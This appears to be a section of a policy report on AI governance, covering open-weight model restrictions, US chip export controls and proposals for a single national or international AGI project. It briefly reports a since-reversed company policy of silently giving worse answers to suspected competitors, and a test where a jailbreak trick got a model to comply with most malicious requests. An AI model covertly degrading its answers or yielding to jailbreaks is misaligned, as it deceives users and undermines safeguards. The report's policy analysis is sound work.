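Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought the question back that month. Anyone could download it, and it came close to the frontier on many general tasks, though not in cyberattacks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the competing proposals that followed within days. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models strengthen American developers and cyber defenders, and his company organised a letter supporting open models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but he did not support a blanket ban on open models.

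A testing rule can have much the same effect as a ban on open models above a certain level of ability. Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic, but its developer has good filters. The closed version might pass the test, but the open version would fail because the tester has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. The same rule would then allow companies to sell the strongest models but not to publish their weights. Masnick makes this complaint in the headline, which says that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models but "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

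Treating the open version of a model differently is justified if it is more dangerous, which marginal risk is supposed to measure. A good law would therefore require testers to compare a model with the internet and with the open models people already have. Testing only whether a model could give dangerous information would block many releases for no benefit.

In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that businesses now using open models would have to buy access from companies like Anthropic. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework exempt small developers, which addresses much of his objection about cost but not the one about businesses that use open models. That second objection also applied to SB 1047.

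*Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the bill would apply only to harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The high threshold would exclude everyday misuse. A single department would decide quickly, but developers of open models would depend on the political priorities of whoever ran it.

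Members of Congress proposed both restricting AI releases and promoting American open models. In September 2026 neither the House nor the Senate had voted on any power to block releases, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had drafted one, along with a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws. The same month, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) described separate legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect people from liability if they met certain conditions.

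### Zuckerberg and Konwinski

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his case for wide access on 28 July. According to Axios, he presented "personal superintelligence", a very capable AI for each individual, as a safeguard against control of the technology by a few companies and governments. This is a serious answer to the danger of tyranny, because people with capable AI of their own are harder to dominate, but it doesn't address the fear that one person in a million will use the same AI to start an epidemic. More defenders would help in cybersecurity, where they can find and repair flaws themselves, but they would help less against a virus, because a citizen with an excellent model still has to wait for a vaccine.

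A company can also provide wide access without releasing a model's weights. Meta could give everyone a free assistant that runs on Meta's computers, which would let the company filter dangerous requests but would also leave it in control of the assistant. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The protection he describes requires people to hold AI that no company can withdraw or alter, and such AI is also the hardest to keep from terrorists.

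Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who can work on the best models. His example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make.

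He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power and access to leading models for independent scientists to do frontier research. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that more researchers would find more of them. He compares the choice to one made in the early days of the internet, when engineers kept the basic protocols open even though large telephone and computer companies had reasons to close them.

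The comparison is imperfect, because a network protocol can't advise anyone on making a weapon. Konwinski's proposal is still more compatible with the bioweapons argument than Zuckerberg's, since he rejects "openness at all costs". A commons could let thousands of vetted researchers examine a dangerous model without releasing the model or its weights to the public. That would spread knowledge and some power beyond the companies. Money is the main difficulty. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Someone would also have to decide whom to admit, so researchers would still need the kind of permission he objects to, though perhaps from more accountable people.

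### Cheap Chinese models and the question of motive

Critics find the timing of the warnings suspicious. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. By October the Manhattan Institute considered Chinese models the global default for developers who wanted open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI may be losing customers to them.

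The commercial motive is real, but it can't explain when the warnings began. Amodei raised the biological danger in July 2023, when Chinese models posed little threat to Anthropic's sales. The companies' positions also don't always match their interests. OpenAI and Google sell closed models too, yet both signed Nvidia's letter. Masnick reports that they signed only days after its publication, once their absence had become news, so they may have been protecting their reputations. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because people who download them need chips to run them.

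A restriction's effects are better evidence than its proponents' motives. If the US government barred American businesses from using Chinese models, American AI companies would gain customers immediately, but a terrorist would ignore the ban and download the models. Other worries, such as hidden flaws in the models, might justify the ban, but the bioweapons argument gives it almost no support.

A rule against publishing dangerous weights fits the argument better, since it would apply before they spread. But an American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing. If Chinese developers keep releasing models of similar ability, American restraint would remove little of the risk and mostly move users from American open models to Chinese ones. To address this, Amodei proposes making it harder for Chinese developers to build such models, by limiting their access to chips and to the outputs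 of American models.

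## Export controls and which countries may have advanced AI

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In November 2026 it introduced controls on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

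### Why governments can control chips

Hardly anyone can make an advanced chip, though anyone who has a model's file can copy it. American companies such as Nvidia design the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories need to print very fine circuits. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and chipmaking tools are the most significant factor the United States can control in the AI competition (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

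Frontier developers also need hundreds of thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than a small shipment. The United States applies its export law to chips made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid a sale from Taiwan to China. But a company can get around these controls by renting time on chips in a foreign data centre.

The first Trump administration encouraged the Netherlands to block sales of ASML's best chipmaking machines to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration added broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the government restricted those too. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the 2023 rules also required a licence for sales to any company with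 its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated.

The 2023 rules also covered several countries friendly to both Washington and Beijing, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that officials feared Chinese institutions were using chips there through cloud services or shell companies. The Emirati company G42 got access to Nvidia's chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. Negotiating such deals one at a time was slow, and the Diffusion Rule was meant to replace many of them with standard terms.

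### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | No limit |
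| Two | Most of the world, including India and almost two dozen NATO members | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Three | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Almost none |

Several exceptions softened the limits for tier two. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that orders of up to about 1,700 chips would need no licence and would not count towards a country's cap. A company based in tier two could apply for trusted status, which would let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met security standards and gave assurances that it wouldn't use the chips to violate human rights.

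Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could get a broader permission to build data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 in India, while all Indian buyers without trusted status would have had to share 50,000.

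The cap would not have prevented a country from training a large model at the time. At the rate used earlier for a typical training chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips would complete in about 58 days. The cap would have mattered more as leading companies moved to clusters several times that size.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Developers would have needed permission to send these weights to many countries, though American and allied companies could still run their own models in most places. No existing model met the threshold, according to Winter-Levy. The rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

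The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was justified partly by an argument from catastrophe. It cited 2024 assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, which warned that AI might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. But these warnings were forecasts, and the controlled studies published by then had found no clear benefit to attackers who used AI for planning.

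A cap of 50,000 chips is also poorly suited to stopping a terrorist, who could run a downloaded model on a handful of chips. It makes more sense as a limit on a state, or on a state's use of another country's data centres. The White House gave a commercial reason too, saying it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

### Objections and withdrawal

Limiting chip sales costs chipmakers money, so the rule isn't simply a case of the AI industry profiting from fear. The Japan Times (2025) reported fierce industry opposition. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, as did Oracle, which sells cloud computing and called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Anthropic, which sells access to models, not chips, supported the rule. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, praised its approach in a *Wall Street Journal* article.

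The companies warned that countries in tier two would buy from China. Biden's officials replied that China couldn't meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone export many, and that Huawei did not seem to have built a single data centre abroad with its advanced AI chips. That was a good answer in the short run. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also raised the possibility that countries short of chips would build on open models, to which China was the most prolific contributor. Chinese open models did later become the global default, but the rule was not in force, so it can't be blamed for their success.

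Affected countries also objected to the rule. In *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, published in *The Diplomat*, Oktay argued that it would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with the United States against China. CSIS thought Washington was understating the damage to countries such as India, Indonesia and Malaysia, which had been on course to become the world's third-largest home for data centres by 2026. Winter-Levy thought much of the rule was sound but warned that other countries might see it as coercion to entrench American technology firms. Few of them planned data centres big enough to reach the rule's limits, but those that did had the best chance of developing their own AI industries.

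On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It did not dispute the dangers that Biden's officials had described. The caps never took effect, so it is unknown whether they would have prevented any harm.

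The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for licensing some chip sales there, including checks on customers and a limit on shipments of each product to half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers bought a million of one chip, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, ten times the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have given India. The government still approves sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, although Chhabra had urged senators in December 2025 to resist them.

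### The argument for a democratic lead

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues for keeping democracies ahead in AI. It proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support. *2028*, published by his company Anthropic in May 2026, develops the argument and makes three separate claims about why the Chinese Communist Party must not lead.

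One argument is about war. China's military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a state that controls a new model could use it within weeks. If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before an American company did, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This claim has the best evidence, because outsiders confirmed what Mythos Preview could do. But any government that gets such a model first has the same advantage. For example, the US National Security Agency used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, which people in Brazil and Indonesia also use.

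Anthropic's second concern is that AI would let a government carry out repression with far fewer willing officials. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition with biometric records and monitoring of communications. This system didn't need a frontier model, which shows the limits of export controls. A government two years behind the frontier could still automate a great deal of censorship and surveillance.

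Keeping China behind also doesn't ensure that the countries and companies in the lead use AI well. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, acknowledges this by including democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power. Export controls on foreign governments do nothing to restrain Washington or the companies it protects.

The remaining claim is that a lead gives more time for safety work. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get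 round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

A lead over China helps prevent catastrophe only if the leading companies use the extra time to work on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another for customers and staff, and that pressure would remain even without Chinese competitors. Export controls leave frontier AI to these rivals, unlike proposals for a single state-led project. Chinese competition can add to the pressure by giving each American company a patriotic reason not to slow down.

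A stronger safety argument for chip controls is that they could delay the spread of dangerous open models. Moonshot published a model of roughly the same class as Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If chip controls had stretched that gap to a year, defenders would have had five more months to repair their software.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic illustrates the choice with two imagined futures. In the one it hopes for, Congress and the White House tighten the controls in 2026, stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and promote American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes an advance as big as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety.

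In the other future, Washington does too little. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have got further into infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI to poorer countries from data centres that run on older Chinese chips. They can spare these chips because American chips meet much of the demand in China.

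These scenarios are conjecture, and they leave out the futures that would count most against Anthropic's advice. The United States might gain a two-year lead and abuse it. The controls might slow China only until it built its own chip industry, after which it would have no reason to listen to Washington. The scenarios also change several policies at once, so even if the good scenario came true, it would be hard to know how much the chip controls had contributed.

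In Anthropic's preferred future, a few laboratories lead the frontier and "All are based in the US". This makes concentration part of the goal, whereas supporters of restriction usually treat it as a drawback they accept for safety. Anthropic would almost certainly be one of those laboratories. It says it wants to share the benefits of AI widely, but a country that relies on an American company for AI can suddenly lose access. In June 2026, every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut them off.

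American policy groups openly describe the commercial value of this dependence. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends exporting US-operated cloud services, partly because they create more "stickiness" than hardware sales. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem will win and describes a "commercial moat". Both want the government to promote exports, so their position on how many chips should go abroad is closer to Nvidia's than to the Diffusion Rule's. But buying chips leaves a customer more independent than renting them.

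### Whether the controls have worked

China has less computing power than the United States. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably produced about a hundred times as many. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that export controls have left them short of computing power, and that this shortage is one of their main constraints.

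Anthropic dismisses Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile because, it says, the officials want to influence American policy. Chinese executives' complaints call for the same caution, since the executives want to buy more chips and may need to explain to investors why their companies are behind. Their complaints are still believable because they fit the production figures.

China's AI models trail America's by much less than its chips do. Anthropic puts the American lead in models at at least several months, similar to the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyberattacks. Anthropic attributes this to evasion of export controls and to distillation. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. American officials and news reports say DeepSeek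 trained a recent model on banned chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which the rules did not forbid at the time.

The evidence therefore fits two opposite conclusions. Chips may be decisive, with Chinese companies keeping up only because they can get around the controls. Or clever engineering may matter more, in which case they would have stayed close anyway. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", which is difficult to reconcile with its account of how easily China's leading companies got around them. It could fairly reply that China might have caught up without them.

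Anthropic's statements differ on how much computing power matters. In its May paper, the company attributed most of AI's historical performance gains to using more of it. In December, Kaplan attributed more of the recent progress to better algorithms. Both claims can be true if, as Anthropic argues, researchers need a lot of computing power to test ideas for better algorithms. But algorithms spread more easily than chips because others can learn them from published papers, so the more progress depends on algorithms, the faster it will probably spread.

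### Self-reliance and retaliation

Critics have long predicted that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already trying, since its main subsidy programmes began years before 2022, and that it has made little progress with the hardest parts. The fall in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's doesn't prove that China has made little progress. If Nvidia's output tripled in 2027, Huawei could increase its own by half and still drop from 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to 2 per cent.

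The controls may also have guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Chhabra argues that Beijing will buy American technology only until China can make its own. If he is right, selling more chips to China wouldn't keep it dependent on American ones, and refusing to sell them costs the United States mainly revenue. China would need years to become self-reliant, so the controls could work until 2028 and fail by 2035. That would be good enough for someone who, like Anthropic, expects the decisive developments in AI within two years.

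RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes that timetable. It argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when the real contest is a marathon to put AI to use throughout each country's economy. In a marathon, having the best model a year or two early matters less, and losing customers and angering allies does more harm.

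China has shown that it can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology products need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the truce that followed, in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its own restrictions to more companies. This is evidence that chip controls can worsen a trade conflict, but not that they make Chinese laboratories more reckless. That effect is plausible, since a government told that its rival means to "lock in" a lead has a reason to hurry. Anthropic instead expects Beijing to negotiate more readily if it is behind, but neither view has much evidence behind it.

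### The rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department finally addressed overseas renting in November 2026, after a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to the Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. According to a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, those ties enabled more than $7 billion in sales to China.

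The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

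The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 chips, so 12 million units is about 760 chips. A Chinese company with 760 of these chips would need roughly ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. It could rent from several data centres, but the rule counts linked data centres as one. If the government enforces the rule, it should therefore stop Chinese companies from legally training large models on American chips abroad. A widening gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 would then be the best evidence so far that chips are decisive.

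The rule also revives part of the tier system. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk of diversion there. But it exempts many sales to companies headquartered in the United States, so Amazon could equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could. The exemption has a security reason, since Washington can supervise Amazon more closely, but it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries. The same rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

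China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the party. The foreign ministry's complaint about motive has some basis, because American officials say they want economic leadership as well as security. Singapore's government, by contrast, confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

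### Congress and the defence bill

Many members of Congress think the administration has been too lenient. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law. Senators have proposed tracking chips, reviewing licences for sales to China, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The ban would leave case-by-case sales of the H200 in place, because the H200 is one generation behind Blackwell. In the opinion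 piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, opposes including the controls in the defence bill because they would harm the American chip industry.

The bill would also limit what a president can trade away. In November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that believed these chips could decide the balance of power would be unlikely to delay restrictions to preserve a trade truce. A fixed ban fits the argument for a democratic lead better, but it would leave the president with less to offer Beijing in return for cooperation on AI safety.

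## Proposals for a single national or international AI project

Export controls hold back other countries but leave several American companies competing to build frontier AI. Some writers and officials want to put the most advanced work into a single project, run by one government or several. The best-known precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand its atomic bombs to an international authority.

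### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the authority would have owned all the raw material for bombs and taken over every nuclear activity with a military use. Countries could still have run nuclear power stations under licence, using fuel from the authority. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

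Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version on 14 June. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to insist on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and settle how to enforce the ban afterwards.

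The UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

One obstacle to the Baruch Plan was the order of its steps. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, with the United States keeping its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan required it to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Baruch also fought hard over the veto, but it probably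 mattered little, because the only real sanction for breaking the treaty was war, and a veto couldn't stop other countries from declaring it.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement badly enough to reach one. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years. Stalin had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where he had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

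A single AI project would face some of the same obstacles, and several new ones. Governments owned nuclear technology in 1946, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it worldwide. A copied model is also easier to hide than a uranium mine or a bomb test. No AI catastrophe has yet shown people the danger as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, but that further progress in AI has no obvious point where it stops being useful. Countries would therefore have a lasting reason to cheat. But in 2021, before the American chip controls of 2022, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about one another and had less opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did.

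### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The Baruch Plan dealt with a weapon that only governments could afford. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if an equally destructive weapon were cheap. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the paper, describes how he compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

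The blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's example of an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Police mostly catch murderers after the crime, which would be too late if each murderer could destroy a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes in advance, and no global authority can reliably stop states from harming one another. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or something as bad, such as the loss of more than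 half of global output for over a decade. If the hypothesis is true, civilisation needs much stronger preventive policing and global government to survive. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that Bostrom regards its truth as an open question.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't by itself justify a single AI project. If anyone could build a dangerous AI system on a home computer, governments would have to watch everyone, and a central laboratory would help little. A monopoly makes more sense while dangerous AI requires a large data centre, because inspectors then have few places to watch. Even then, an authority strong enough to stop every catastrophic technology might become a permanent tyranny.

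### Who would build, and who would be watching

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a national project in a June 2024 essay. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle it. The leading companies would work for the government, perhaps as defence contractors do, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He stressed the catastrophe of a Chinese victory, in which "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

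That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at essentially all intellectual work. It wanted long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and cloud companies. But Congress could follow this advice without merging the companies or barring others from developing AGI.

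Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) were more worried about losing control of AI than about who won the race to build it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, they proposed making one international facility the world's only legal developer of advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would make cloud companies block any other training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would use chip controls against countries that stayed out. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them so that researchers could understand and limit them, and build more capable ones only once it had proved these safe. It would keep sensitive systems off the internet, and researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. Members would share the scientific results and, later, the profits.

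MAGIC would have ended the incumbents' frontier business, so it is hard to see as regulatory capture by them. However, Miotti worked at Conjecture, a company developing one of the safer designs the paper mentions, though the paper concedes there is little evidence that such designs work. The paper also does not address whether governments would agree to the treaty, and it offers few protections against the consortium's managers or most powerful members.

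Falling costs would make the monopoly difficult to enforce. At the prices and speeds used earlier for a typical chip, a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the consortium would have had to lower its limit to about 4 × 10²² operations by December 2026 to keep others from gaining the same abilities. A run of that size costs about $50,000, which small companies and university laboratories could afford, so enforcers would have to look for violations there. Hausenloy and colleagues say the limit should fall over time, but they present the rule as one that cloud companies could apply with the monitoring they already have.

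In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that nobody build AI that is highly autonomous, general and more capable than people. He would put hard caps on the computing used to train and to run models, and encourage more limited tools. He argues that such AI would be uncontrollable by its nature, whoever built it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published a third strategy in 2025. A summary of it, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, calls a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence "ill-advised". Controlled superintelligence might give one country complete power over the others, so its rivals would have strong reason to stop the project. They could start with secret sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual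 assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Their strategy also includes nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and competition between states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI.

| | US government-led project | MAGIC | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | American companies working for the government | One international facility | Several states and their companies, but none makes a bid for superintelligence |
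| Who is kept out | China and other rivals, and perhaps American companies outside the project | Everyone else above 10²⁴ operations | Terrorists and other rogue actors |
| Who oversees | The president and Congress | The member states | Rival states, through spying and threats |

Deterrence avoids a monopoly, but it gives no one responsibility for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that deterrence would last. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but better algorithms would eventually let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If security improved enough to stop cyberattacks and spies, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence in a particular building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence could gain useful time, and they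 cannot say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

### Whether to race

The case for a national crash project assumes that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma and then change two of the payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

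| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to the outcome where both sides race, because racing makes catastrophes more likely. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Governments can't speed up lawmaking and treaty negotiations to match. AI might also help one side find the other's nuclear weapons, or shorten the time leaders have to make decisions, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

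Racing alone is less attractive because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. A country with a small lead might not be able to dominate a rival just behind it, and the rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If the winner lost control of its AI, it would have no advantage.

The new numbers weaken the case for racing but don't reverse it. Under them, racing is only as good as holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. The argument against racing therefore also depends on racing provoking the rival to race. Let *r* be the chance that the rival races if the country does, and *h* the chance that it races if the country holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2*r* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*h*, so holding back is better when *h* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If racing is certain to provoke the rival, holding back is better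 when the chance that the rival would have raced anyway is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so two-thirds is an illustration, not an estimate.

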